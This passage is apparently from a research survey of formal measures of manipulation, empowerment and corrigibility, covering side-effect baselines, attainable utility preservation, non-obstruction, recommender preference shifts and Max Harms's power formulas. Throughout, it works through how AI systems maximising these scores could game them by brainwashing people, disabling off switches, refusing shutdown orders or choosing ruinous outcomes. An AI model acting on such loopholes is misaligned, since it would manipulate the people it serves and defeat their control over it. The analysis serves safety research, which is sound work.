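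They use the model to distinguish real assistance from paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination, and offer it as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists. They say it is not currently meant for automating compliance. Heitzig and Potham object that an AI would need a deep understanding of human life to apply this approach, and that the list of basic capabilities is hard to draw up. They prefer to start from the structure of the world, meaning which actions lead to which outcomes.

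### The list of goals and the model of the person

Structure alone doesn't determine what counts as one goal. Suppose an AI can give someone either a piano or a garden. If the list of goals includes playing each of 100 pieces and growing each of three crops, the piano is worth 6.6 bits and the garden 1.6. If the 100 pieces are merged into a single goal, "play the piano", the piano is worth 0 bits, less than the garden. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in more variations than others and that people could manipulate the list.

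They suggest avoiding the choice by making every possible state of the world a goal. But this brings back the problem with channel capacity. Counting every stage of every history, she can reach 585 states within three steps using the toggle board from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, and 28 using the working controls. The AI would again give her the toggles. To avoid that, somebody has to say that toggles matter less, and then the measure relies on the kind of judgement that London and Heidari ask for.

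Errors in the model of the person are harder to notice. If the AI believes that her β is 3 when it is really 1, it offers her 19 options and expects her to choose correctly 53% of the time, but she does so only 13% of the time. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a model of people that is convenient for the AI and wrong. The model is also hard to check because most of its predictions concern goals she doesn't have. We can watch what a nurse does, but not what she would have done if she had wanted to be a carpenter, so the AI has to guess from other people's behaviour.

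How the formula scores the paperclip conversion depends on this kind of guess. The formula gives every goal on the list the same weight whatever she currently wants, so the AI neither gains nor loses by making her want something easy. If the AI predicts that after the conversion she would still have the means to become a nurse if she wanted to again, her power is unchanged. Her power falls only if the AI concludes that the conversion has left her unable to act on any other wish, and the AI can never test that conclusion because she will never pursue another goal. The same applies to the philosophy lesson.

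An AI that gives equal weight to every conceivable goal may not be much use to someone with a particular goal. Heitzig and Potham therefore suggest a middle course, in which the AI gradually learns what a person wants and gives those goals more weight. That would make it a better assistant, but it would also give it a reason to change her mind. Suppose she is equally likely to want an easy goal, which she is certain to reach, or a hard one, which she has a 20% chance of reaching. With ζ = 2, the weighted average is (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52. If the AI talks her into wanting only the easy goal and updates its weights, the average rises to 1 and her measured power goes up by almost a full bit, even though she can't do anything she couldn't do before.

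## Comparing the AI with one that does nothing

One way to detect that an AI has talked a person into an easier goal is to predict what she would have wanted, or could have done, if the AI had followed the null policy and done nothing. This doesn't require a theory of what is good for her.

The comparison requires three choices. The first is what to compare, which could be the state of the world, someone's abilities or someone's values. The second is the baseline, because "the AI did nothing" could mean that it never acted at all or that it paused a moment ago. The third is how to measure distance from the baseline. Much of what researchers know about these choices comes from work on *side effects* in robots. For example, a robot told to carry a box across a room may knock over a vase because its reward doesn't account for vases. Researchers have looked for ways to penalise side effects without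 listing everything a robot might break.

### Sushi and vases

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at each step:

total reward = r − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here r is the reward for the task, d is the distance from the baseline, and β sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable β, the robot will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large and there is no other way to earn it, but it will walk round a vase, because knocking it over would save only a little time.

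The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the robot began. This works badly when things other than the robot also change the world. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once he eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, so with two of the three distance measures that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the robot took the dish off the belt. They call this fault *interference*.

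The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to stop him. But in another simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot incurs a penalty for it at every step. Its best plan is to lift the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

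The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the robot had skipped only its latest action. After the rescue, skipping an action leaves the vase off the belt, so the penalties stop and the robot has no reason to put it back. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, skipping the latest action wouldn't have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate both worlds forward, with the robot doing nothing from then on, and compare the results.

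| Baseline | The AI's effect is the difference from | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the AI began | Blocks changes that others make |
| Inaction | The world if the AI had never acted | Undoes its own good effects |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the AI had skipped its latest action | Misses delayed effects unless it simulates both futures |

In their experiments, the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting, but they describe a case where it would fail. If a robot driving a car on a winding road does nothing for a moment, the car crashes. The crash would spill the passenger's coffee anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but it is hard to define an equivalent for every task.

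A similar loophole arises when an AI talks to people. If it tells a person that the shop has closed but doesn't mention the branch round the corner, she stays ignorant of the branch, as she would have if the AI had said nothing. Any baseline in which the AI stays silent therefore puts no penalty on withholding information.

### From states to abilities

The distance measure can also create bad incentives. If the penalty depends only on how hard it would be for the robot to get back to the baseline, then once the robot has broken one vase, breaking another 99 adds no penalty, because it already can't get back. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how much less easily the robot can reach each possible state than it could from the baseline, and average these reductions over all states.

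They considered using empowerment but found that it can miss the loss of some options when others replace them. Suppose the robot destroys the sushi and puts a vase in its place. It can no longer reach the states that contain sushi, but it can reach just as many that contain a vase, so its empowerment may not change. Likewise, a person's empowerment may not change if they lose the chance to be a nurse but gain the chance to be a baker. Comparing individual states or goals would show the loss.

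Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare goals. The *attainable utility* of a goal is the score an agent could expect if it pursued that goal as well as possible from now on. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, gives the AI a list of extra goals that it isn't trying to achieve and penalises it for changing its ability to achieve them:

Penalty = Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

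Adjusted reward = R − λ × Penalty / Σ Q(s, ∅)

Q(s, a) is the attainable utility of one extra goal after action a in state s, ∅ is doing nothing, and both sums run over the extra goals. R is the reward for the task, and λ sets how cautious the AI is. Suppose a robot has three extra goals, each with an attainable utility of 10 if it does nothing, and breaking a vase would reduce one of these utilities to 4. The first sum is then 6 and the second is 30, so with λ = 0.67 the robot loses 0.67 × 6/30, or about 0.13, in reward for breaking the vase. It does so only if that earns more than 0.13 in extra task reward.

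The extra goals can be random and unrelated to vases. Turner and colleagues gave their simulated robots 30 goals that assigned random scores to the states of a small grid, and as few as five were enough to produce good behaviour. Wedging a crate in a corner, for example, makes many goals harder to achieve, so a robot that avoids interfering with random goals will probably also avoid interfering with the goal its designers forgot to specify.

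AUP with the stepwise baseline passed all five test grids, each testing for a different unwanted behaviour. With the starting-state baseline, the robot blocked a pallet that was already moving towards a person. With the inaction baseline, it rescued a vase and then put it back in danger.

Another version penalised only decreases in ability, and the robot using it disabled its off switch. A robot can do more when it is running than when it is off, so avoiding shutdown counts as a gain, which this version ignores. AUP counts changes in both directions, but it still has to look several steps ahead. Suppose one of the extra goals is to stay switched on, worth one point per step with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it at the next step is worth 249, so comparing single actions gives a penalty of 1. If the AI simulates doing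 nothing until the shutdown happens, the penalty is close to 250.

AUP penalises an AI for persuading a person not to press the shutdown button, just as it does for disabling the button, because both leave the AI running. This is desirable, but AUP also penalises the AI for truthfully warning her that stopping now will corrupt her files, if the warning makes her wait. The penalty depends on the AI's abilities and not on hers, so the AI could kill her without penalty if her choices make no difference to what it can do.

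*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to use any scoring function in place of attainable utilities. It adjusts λ as results come in, which gives a statistical guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This could help limit manipulation if somebody could specify which conversations count as undesirable outcomes. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes a version of AUP one of five objectives for an AI, alongside deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth and doing the task. The objectives are strictly ranked, so a gain on one can't make up for a loss on a higher one. Truthfulness has to be a separate objective because AUP doesn't penalize a lie that leaves the AI's abilities unchanged.

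### No worse off at any goal

Turner later moved the comparison from the AI's abilities to the person's. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if switching it on leaves her no worse off at any of them:

V(g, AI on) ≥ V(g, AI off) for every goal g in the set

V(g) is how well things would turn out by the standard of g if she wanted g and pursued it in her own fallible way. Suppose the set contains three goals:

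| Goal | AI off | AI on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become a nurse | 5 | 9 | +4 |
| Become a carpenter | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Sail round the world | 5 | 4 | −1 |

Her average rises from 5 to 6.3, so maximising the average would favour switching the AI on. The AI still obstructs her as a sailor and fails the condition. Turner allows a small tolerance so that trivial failures don't count, and this AI would pass with a tolerance of one point. If we instead penalised the sum of changes in both directions, as AUP does, the total would be 6, and 5 of those points would come from improvements, so this kind of penalty discourages an assistant from helping.

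The condition also handles the paperclip conversion well. We imagine that she wants to be a nurse. We then switch on the AI, let it convert her, and score the result by how much nursing she does. The score is close to zero, as it is for every other goal except making paperclips. Heitzig and Potham's formula could miss this loss, but this score includes the effect of the AI's influence on her.

The closed shop isn't a problem either, because someone who wants chocolate does better when she knows which shops are open. The queen's servants also pass, provided they would bring any dish she might want. Turner accepts this kind of result. He thinks we want to be able to correct an AI mainly because we can't be sure that an AI we couldn't correct would leave us able to get what we want.

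The philosophy lesson is a harder case. Suppose a person wants to be rich, but after a year of ethics lessons from an AI, she gives most of her money away. She is worse off by the standard of her original goal, so by that standard the AI has obstructed her. We could avoid this result by assuming she started with a different goal, such as living by whatever values she would hold after studying philosophy. But then the AI would have to identify those values, which could depend on what she reads.

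The result also depends on what would have happened with the AI off. Turner points out that if a hostile AI is about to take over anyway, an AI that kills everyone first is not obstructive. Persuasion raises a milder version of this problem, because the condition permits more manipulation when the existing influences on a person are worse. In the outside persuader case, suppose the recruiter would cut her score at her present goals from 5 to 1. An AI that shields her passes easily, as it should. But an AI that drives the recruiter away and then manipulates her for its own purposes also passes, as long as it leaves her with at least 1.

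Turner offers non-obstruction as a way of thinking about AI, not as a test anyone can run. To run it, we would have to know how a person would behave with goals she doesn't have, and how the AI would affect her in each case. He also assumes that she has one definite goal, and concedes that the condition may not make sense otherwise.

### Comparing what people want

Third, we can compare the person's values. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, did this for the software that picks posts and videos for people's feeds. A system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to change its users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues chose a few "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust and measured how far a system's effect departed from those, without trying to define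 which changes are bad.

The first safe shift is no change at all, which is the starting-state baseline applied to a mind. They call it very crude, since people's tastes change anyway. For the second they wanted to know how a user's preferences would develop if she could see everything available and choose freely. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substituted the preferences she would develop if the system showed her random items. Their distance is

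D = Σ expected value of (x · u − x · u_safe)

where x is the item she chooses at each step, u is her preferences at the time, and u_safe is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives how engaging it is to someone with those preferences.

Suppose an angry political video scores 8 under her current preferences, 2 under her initial ones and 3 under those a random feed would have given her. The distances from the first score to the other two are 6 and 5. The penalised system maximises the sum of the three scores, which is 13 for this video. A calmer video that scores 6, 6 and 5 has a sum of 17, so the system shows her that one, even though she would find it less engaging now.

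To make this comparison before releasing a system, designers need to predict how the system would change people. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on past feeds and the choices users made from them. The network estimates a user's preferences at each step, and designers can use it to simulate how those preferences would develop under a different feed. The method relies on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, since nobody can observe preferences directly.

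They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The next table gives the engagement with the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 users and judged by three sets of preferences. The short-sighted systems maximised the score at the current step, and the long-term systems maximised the total score.

| System | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed | Sum |
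|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system made users happiest but also changed their preferences the most. Judged by their original preferences, their eventual choices were worth nothing. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, which a company that sells advertising might consider substantial.

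These results show that the penalty can control the three scores in the table. They are weaker evidence that it prevents manipulation, because the penalised systems had trained on those same scores. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulated world to reward manipulation, and they warn that real people's preferences depend on their beliefs about the world, while the simulated users had no such beliefs.

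The learned model of users also overestimated the worst system's results. When both systems trained on simulated interactions, the model estimated the sum for the long-term system without a penalty at 7.2, but the true sum was 3.4. The model still ranked the penalised system well above the unpenalised one, which is good enough for choosing between two systems. But a system that searched hard for feeds the model gets wrong could exploit the error.

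The random feed is not a neutral baseline either. In the simulation, it made users' preferences drift in the opposite direction from the unpenalised systems. It is even less clear what the random equivalent would be for an AI that holds conversations. Random words would teach a philosophy student nothing, and a random library book might change her more than a good teacher would.

### Teaching her and then unteaching her

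Harms's stopgap applies the inaction baseline to a person's values and enters his formula for corrigibility as a similarity score. Both faults that Krakovna and colleagues found in robots have counterparts in conversation.

Offsetting can occur in the philosophy lesson example. The penalty discourages the AI from teaching the woman at all. If it teaches her anyway, because she has asked and the task is worth the penalty, she will differ from how she would have been without the lesson. The AI can then reduce the penalty by talking her out of what she has learned. Harms himself warned that the AI might brainwash people into unlearning whatever it had helped them learn.

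With the starting-state baseline, the AI would interfere again. It would shield her from the recruiter, as most people would want, but also from the friend with strong political opinions and from any novel that might change her.

The inaction baseline does worse in the outside persuader case, because it penalizes the AI for shielding her. Wei Dai, a commenter on Harms's post, thought it would do so even if she had asked for protection. Harms agreed, and added that the AI couldn't even provide a general-purpose tool, such as a fortress, she might use to keep such people out. Suppose that without the AI she has a 90% chance of joining the cult. The AI helps her with a history essay and teaches her to check sources, which happens to lower the chance to 50%. To bring her back to the baseline, the AI would have to recommend the cult. Harms accepted that the AI might end up manipulating people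 on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced them.

### What would have happened instead

Wei Dai also asked what the null policy implies about the rest of the world. People who had paid for an AI that does nothing would probably switch it off and build another one. Harms had already pointed out in his post that if the replacement would gradually change people's values, the baseline would include those changes, and the real AI would have a reason to reproduce them by brainwashing people.

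Harms replied by shortening the deviation. He imagines an AI that makes a quantum random draw every minute and, with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰, does nothing for that minute. Otherwise it acts normally. The baseline is what the person would value if the AI had behaved as it actually did up to this minute and then done nothing for the minute.

This solves the replacement problem, since nobody would replace an AI for pausing for a minute. It also lets the AI protect people from others. If she asks for a fortress, the AI can build it, because pausing for a minute at any point would barely change what she values, even though over the years her values will become very different from what they would have been without it. The philosophy lesson becomes acceptable for the same reason.

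A limit on how much each message can change her values would also allow slow brainwashing. Suppose the AI gets her to value paperclips over 10,000 messages, each of which moves her values one ten-thousandth of the way. Leaving out any one message would hardly matter, so the AI would never exceed the limit. The total change would be large, but it wouldn't distinguish brainwashing from a philosophy course that changed her values as much.

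The one-minute pause is close to the stepwise baseline and has the same difficulty with delayed effects. An AI could plant a doubt today that changes her values next month, much as a robot could put a vase on a conveyor belt that later carries it off the edge. Simulating both futures would reveal this, but it would also show that a fortress built today keeps her out of the cult next month, so the AI would again be penalized for protecting her. The short comparison permits the fortress only because it ignores later effects, so it also misses manipulation that works through them.

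Harms called the version with the similarity score obviously inadequate and presented the shorter deviation as something to try. Another commenter suggested replacing silence with a different baseline. When a person asks for a philosophy lesson, the AI would consider the ordinary ways of giving one and avoid any that would influence her values unusually much or unusually little. This resembles the "keep following the road" baseline for the car, and it suits the lesson much better than silence because she asked for a teacher and teachers influence people. Harms thought it might work but worried about how the AI would use its allowance. A propagandist might offer the AI resources to change her values, and the AI could use its whole allowance doing so while teaching her very little. The proposal also requires a record of how ordinary teaching affects people, and it would allow any manipulation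 that ordinary teachers already practise.

### The choice of goal

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that any measure based on attainable utility could define manipulation. Such measures assume that an agent is free to choose what to do, when in fact its decisions have causes. For example, we can calculate how well a person would do as a nurse if she chose nursing and as a carpenter if she chose carpentry. An AI that knows which sentence will make her choose nursing could manipulate her by saying it, and neither number would change, because we calculate each one by taking her choice as given.

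This objection is strong against applying AUP to a person's abilities, but weaker against non-obstruction, which starts with each goal and includes whatever the AI then does to her. If the sentence would turn every aspiring carpenter into a nurse, her score as a carpenter falls and the AI fails the condition. But a woman who hasn't decided between nursing and carpentry has no definite goal to start the calculation from, and she is the person the AI can steer most easily.

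Byrnes also considers limiting the AI's overall impact, since changing what someone wants usually has large consequences. He rejects this because good advice has large consequences too. If an AI warns a person that her project is dangerous and she abandons it, the AI has changed her life and perhaps many others. An AI designed to keep its impact low would do better to say nothing and let her carry on.

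## Max Harms's formulas for power, empowerment and manipulation

In a series of posts on corrigibility published in June 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to combine two aims in a single score, which rises with the power an AI gives a person and falls as her values depart from what they would have been under the null policy. An AI that only increased her power would have no reason to leave her values alone, but if it only avoided changing things, it would have no reason to give her an unwelcome warning. In the overview, *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), he calls the formulas a "fake framework" for toy problems. In November 2025 he reported that an AI maximising power as he had defined it would have a reason to ruin the world.

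### The queen's orders

Harms starts from the idea that someone has power over part of the world if her values shape it through her actions. His causal diagram has four points:

- the *environment*, x, which covers everything that could influence her values, from her genes to what the AI has told her
- her *values*, v, a function that gives every outcome a number within a fixed range, such as −100 to 100
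- her *action*, a, meaning something she does deliberately
- the *domain*, d, the part of the world in question, such as what she eats.

Arrows run from the environment to the other three, from her values to her action and the domain, and from her action to the domain. Her values have a direct arrow to the domain because others may read her wishes from her face and act on them, whatever she does. The fixed range makes different values comparable, since otherwise the largest numbers would dominate.

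Harms first tried measuring the queen's power by comparing what happens when she acts with what happens when she does nothing. This can give the wrong answer when servants ignore her orders. Suppose they wait until she says something, then bring the dish her expression suggests she wants. She gets dinner only if she speaks, so the comparison makes her appear powerful, even though what she says makes no difference.

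His final version asks whether her action would still have worked if it hadn't matched her other signals:

local power(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here E stands for the expected value, and v judges both outcomes. The calculation also uses a second set of values, v′, drawn at random from a distribution called Q. In the first term, she acts as someone with values v would, but anyone who reads her face sees v′. In the second term, both her action and her face come from v′. In symbols, with P for the AI's model of the world:

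- first term: a comes from P(A | x, v), then d from P(D | x, v′, a)
- second term: a′ comes from P(A | x, v′), then d′ from P(D | x, v′, a′).

The terms differ only in whether her action expresses the values that judge the result. If it makes no difference, she has no power.

Harms calls his queen Alice. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants are careless and bring what she ordered only 70% of the time, and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.645, and each of the others with a probability of 0.1775. The first term is

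0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5

For the second term, Q gives each dish a random whole number from −100 to 100. A queen with random tastes is equally likely to order any of the three dishes, so the term is their average value to Alice, (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or 13.3. Her local power is about 31.

| Servants | First term | Second term | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring her order 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31 |
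| Always bring her order | 70 | 13.3 | 57 |
| Ignore her order and read her face | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

In the last row, Alice gets pizza every night, but the first term depends on what would happen if her face showed someone else's tastes. The servants would then bring that person's favourite, whatever Alice ordered. Under channel capacity, her score depended on whether facial expressions counted as actions. Harms counts only deliberate actions, which gives the intended answer here. Someone still has to decide which signals are deliberate, since a sigh at the sight of broccoli could be a reflex or an intentional hint.

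### Why the values are imaginary

Local power takes one set of values as given. To get power, Harms averages over many:

power(x) = the average of local power(x, v), with v drawn from Q

This makes power independent of what she wants, as in Heitzig and Potham's formula. It also means Q appears twice, once for the values used to judge the result and once for the values that replace them.

If Q were the AI's best estimate of her real values, the AI could raise her power by making her values more random. Suppose she loves either pizza or cake, giving 1 to her favourite and 0 to the other, and her servants always obey. Her power is then the probability that, of two independent draws from Q, one favours pizza and the other cake. If the AI is 90% sure that she loves pizza, her power is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If it scrambled her tastes until either was equally likely, her power would rise to 0.5.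 If it were certain of her tastes, her power would be zero, even though her servants always obey. When her power is negative, the AI could instead raise it by making her values more predictable.

Harms therefore fixes Q in advance, so that nothing the AI does to her real values can change it. There are infinitely many possible value functions, so he can't weight them equally and instead gives simpler ones more weight. He calls this choice somewhat arbitrary.

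The weighting of values matters whenever different values compete for the same resources. One common simplicity weighting halves a value's weight for each extra bit in its description, so values that take 100 more bits to describe count for about 10⁻³⁰ as much. "As many paperclips as possible" has a short description, while a description of what a person actually cares about is probably very long. An AI that couldn't prepare for every possible order would therefore prepare mainly for orders nobody is likely to give.

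Harms also fixes the environment before he considers different values, which removes false evidence that the world responds to the person. He imagines an AI that uses a random number to choose both what to aim for and what to make her want. If we didn't fix the number first, we could infer the AI's aim from what she wants, and we would conclude that her wishes had come true.

### Multiplying power by similarity

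The *power gain* from a policy π is the rise in her expected power over the null policy π₀:

power gain(π) = E[power(x) under π] − E[power(x) under π₀]

Harms calls this "empowerment". Like channel capacity, it gives the AI no reason to avoid brainwashing, and he expects an AI that maximised it to reshape her values completely if that made her more powerful. To discourage this, he compares the values she is likely to have under each policy:

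manipulation(π) = (1 + loss) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

The loss is the size of the power gain when that gain is negative, and zero otherwise. P(V | π) gives the probability that she will hold each possible set of values if the AI follows π. The similarity, sim, is 1 if the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they stop overlapping.

If the AI leaves her values unchanged but reduces her power by 5 units, manipulation is 6/1 − 1 = 5. If it leaves her power unchanged but halves the similarity, manipulation is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. If it does both, the result is 11. Locking her in a room therefore counts as manipulation, which is broader than the word's ordinary meaning, since nobody has influenced what she believes or wants. But counting lost power also means that the formula covers lies that don't change her values. If the AI tells her that an open shop has closed, she stays at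 home, her action no longer gets her what she wants, and her power falls. If the shop really has closed, telling her so doesn't lower her power.

In an earlier sketch, Harms had awarded points for good behaviour and deducted 200 for manipulation. But almost any action has some tiny chance of changing a person's values, so an AI would lose the 200 points whatever it did. He replaced the sketch with a product:

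corrigibility(π) = power gain(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Harms preferred a product to a sum because a sum would require him to say how many units of power offset a given change in values. He reasoned that a product requires both factors to be high for a policy to score well. But a product still sets a trade-off between them. If the AI can double the human's power gain, the similarity in values can fall by almost half and the score will still rise.

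Harms suggests using exp(−KL) as the similarity, where KL = Σ p ln(p/p₀), p is the probability of each set of values under the AI's policy, and p₀ is its probability under the null policy. He doesn't test the product with numbers. As a test, suppose that under the null policy a person is equally likely to end up caring most about wealth or about leisure. One policy helps her with whatever she asks, which gives a power gain of 30 and happens to shift the odds to 60/40. Another talks her into caring about wealth, which shifts the odds to 99/1. She then gathers money that would serve almost any goal, for a power gain of 60.

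| Policy | Power gain | KL | Similarity | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with what she asks | 30 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 29.4 |
| Makes her care about wealth | 60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 31.7 |

The AI with the higher corrigibility score is the one that changed what she cares about.

The penalty for converting someone to new values depends on how likely she was to adopt them anyway. If she would have adopted them with probability q under the null policy, making them almost certain multiplies the score by about q. For the paperclip conversion, q might be one in a million. On a scale from −100 to 100, power gain cannot exceed 400, so the conversion would score at most 0.0004, and almost any honest help would score higher. The formula therefore protects people well against bizarre new values, but it protects someone torn between two ordinary ways of life much less, because making either one certain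 only halves the AI's score.

The product also gives the wrong incentive when power gain is negative. A policy that reduces her power by 10 units and leaves her values alone scores −10. If it also changes her values enough to halve the similarity, it scores −5. A perfect maximiser would never choose either policy, because doing nothing scores zero. But an AI that learns by trial and error will try some harmful policies, and this score would penalise it less for those that also change her values.

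Harms lists several faults in his own formula. The similarity factor discourages philosophy lessons, as any comparison with the null policy does. The formula has no special term for warning a person about something she failed to foresee, and it doesn't specify what the AI should do if she dies. It also doesn't make the AI behave safely when its model of the world is wrong.

### Waiting to be told

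The score does well on a single round of the shutdown problem, in which the AI acts, the person acts, and the AI responds. Even if the AI already knows that she wants to switch it off, it doesn't shut itself down at once, because it couldn't then respond to any other order she might have given. It makes sure that she can express what she wants, avoids changing her values, and waits. When she presses the button, it shuts down.

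If the AI talks her out of pressing the button by changing her values, it scores badly because the similarity falls. Lying to her lowers her power, but truthfully warning her that stopping now will corrupt her files raises it, because her decision will then serve her values better. Harms suspects one could prove that any pressure on her action that comes from the AI rather than from her values reduces her power.

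This example has only one decision by the person, and the AI does nothing useful before it. To cover a longer period, Harms gives her separate values and a separate action at each time step, calculates corrigibility for each, and takes the average:

average corrigibility(π) = (1/T) × Σ power gainₜ(π) × sim(P(Vₜ | π), P(Vₜ | π₀))

where T is the number of steps. The AI now has a reason to refuse a shutdown. Suppose there are 100 steps, the AI gives her a power gain of 30 at every step while it obeys her, and it expects her to order a shutdown at step 10. If it obeys, she gets nothing from it afterwards, and the average is 3. If it obeys every order except that one, her power gain might drop to 29 per step, because one of her possible orders no longer works, and the average is 29. For the same reason, the AI may refuse to use up resources that she might want later. Evidence that she won't want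 them makes no difference, because the formula judges her future power by the imaginary values in Q.

The AI will also always have a reason to carry out her early orders, even if she later changes her mind. If she asks for paperclips at the first step, filling the universe with them is the best way to give her power at that step, and that step counts as much as any later one. Harms notes that this could be a blessing if she first asks for a better world and later develops a brain tumour that makes her want something terrible.

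Harms would rather have the AI focus on the present. A policy covers all times at once, so "the present" needs a definition. He points out that a real machine has to work out the time from clocks and memories, and proposes weighting each step by the probability the AI assigns to that step being the current one. If the AI is sure it is at step 10, only that step counts, and obeying the shutdown order scores higher, 30 to 29.

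But like the one-minute pause, this doesn't account for manipulation that takes effect later. Harms considered spreading the weight over a few neighbouring steps, hoping this might make the AI check with her before acting. He also considered a penalty for manipulating her past and future selves, hoping this might restrict the AI to acting on a local scale, but he labelled both hopes wishful thinking.

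### Rewarded for ruin

The fault he published in November 2025 is in the definition of power itself, and it arises even in a single round. To show it, Harms assumes that the person's action reveals exactly which values it came from, and that the AI is capable enough to bring about any outcome. The AI's policy is then a function f that takes two inputs, the values it reads from her face and the values her action expresses, and returns an outcome:

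power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

In 2024 he had reasoned that the AI would maximise this by obeying her. The first term rewards it for following her action. In the second term, the AI sees only v′, so he thought it couldn't do much to make things bad by the standard of v. But the AI can check whether its two inputs match. They always match in the second term, which the formula subtracts, so the AI gains by making the outcome as bad as possible whenever they match.

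Suppose Q contains two equally likely sets of values, a pizza lover's and a cake lover's. Each assigns 1 to its favourite dish, 0 to the other dish and −1 to spoiled food. Obedient servants bring whatever the queen orders. Ruinous servants bring what she orders if the order contradicts her facial expression, and spoiled food if the order matches it.

Half the time, v and v′ are the same. The two terms then cancel, so the spoiled food doesn't lower the ruinous servants' score. The other half of the time, the first term is 1 for both groups, because both bring what was ordered. The second term is 0 for the obedient servants, who bring the other dish, and −1 for the ruinous ones. The difference is therefore 1 for the obedient servants and 2 for the ruinous ones. Averaged with the cases where the difference is 0, this gives 0.5 for obedience and 1 for ruin.

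A real queen's orders usually match her face, so the ruinous servants would nearly always bring her spoiled food. They would obey her only in the mismatched cases, which are mostly hypothetical. If she orders the wrong dish 10% of the time, obedience scores 0.4 and ruin scores 0.8, even though ruin gives her spoiled food at nine meals out of ten. The score rises as the outcome gets worse, so if the servants could find something that both kinds of queen rate at −100, ruin would score 50.5. An AI with this goal would look for the outcome most hated by the widest range of possible people. Harms concludes that it would stop accepting correction, take over the Earth and perhaps torture people.

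The subtraction was meant to make zero represent having no power. Power gain also subtracts a term, but the AI can't affect that term because it depends on what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. In local power, the AI's own policy determines the subtracted term, so the AI can raise the score by making that term worse. Harms advises extreme caution about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values, even imaginary ones.

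He had already noticed a milder version of the problem in 2024, when he wrote that the AI could raise power by making someone with any one possible set of values dislike worlds built for the others, and that this needed more thought. This version doesn't require the AI to read anyone's face. Suppose spiteful servants bring the dish the queen orders, but prepare it so that its value to her falls from 1 to 0.9 and its value to someone with the other taste is −1. When v and v′ differ, the terms are 0.9 and −1, so the difference is 1.9 and the average is 0.95, which is nearly as high as the score for ruin and much higher than the score for plain obedience.

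The flaw went unreported for 17 months. Harms found it while working on a toy problem at another researcher's request. He says in his defence that none of the researchers who had read his work seemed to notice it either, but admits that not many had checked the mathematics.

In his 2024 posts, Harms had warned that building such formulas into the training of a highly capable AI would be a grave mistake. Yet five months before he published the flaw, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) included a formal measure of corrigibility among its proposed training methods. An AI would learn to maximise the measure with simulated people, and its successful attempts would become training data for a language model. The paper left the choice of measure open but cited Harms's 2024 work for it. A simulation in which the AI sees people's actions but can't read their values would not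 have revealed the ruinous policy. An AI that later learned to read those values could then have discovered that the ruinous policy scores better.

### Two repairs

The obvious repair is to drop the subtracted term:

power′(x) = E[v(d)], with v and v′ from Q, a from P(A | x, v) and d from P(D | x, v′, a)

The AI's penalty for ruin is now as large as it should be. Harms worries about unclear orders. The AI would fill the gaps with whatever most simple values favour, which includes having more resources. It might therefore gather power for itself until the person explained what she meant, though it would still have a reason to help her explain.

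The repair also defeats the purpose of the subtraction, which was to exclude outcomes the queen doesn't influence. If servants ignore her and always bring a dish that both kinds of queen rate at 0.95, the original formula gives her no power, and the repaired one gives her 0.95. Under the repaired formula, obedient servants would score 1 if she never made a mistake, but only 0.9 if she ordered the wrong dish 10% of the time, so the AI would score higher by ignoring her.

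Harms's other repair keeps the subtraction but adds a third set of values, v*, also drawn from Q:

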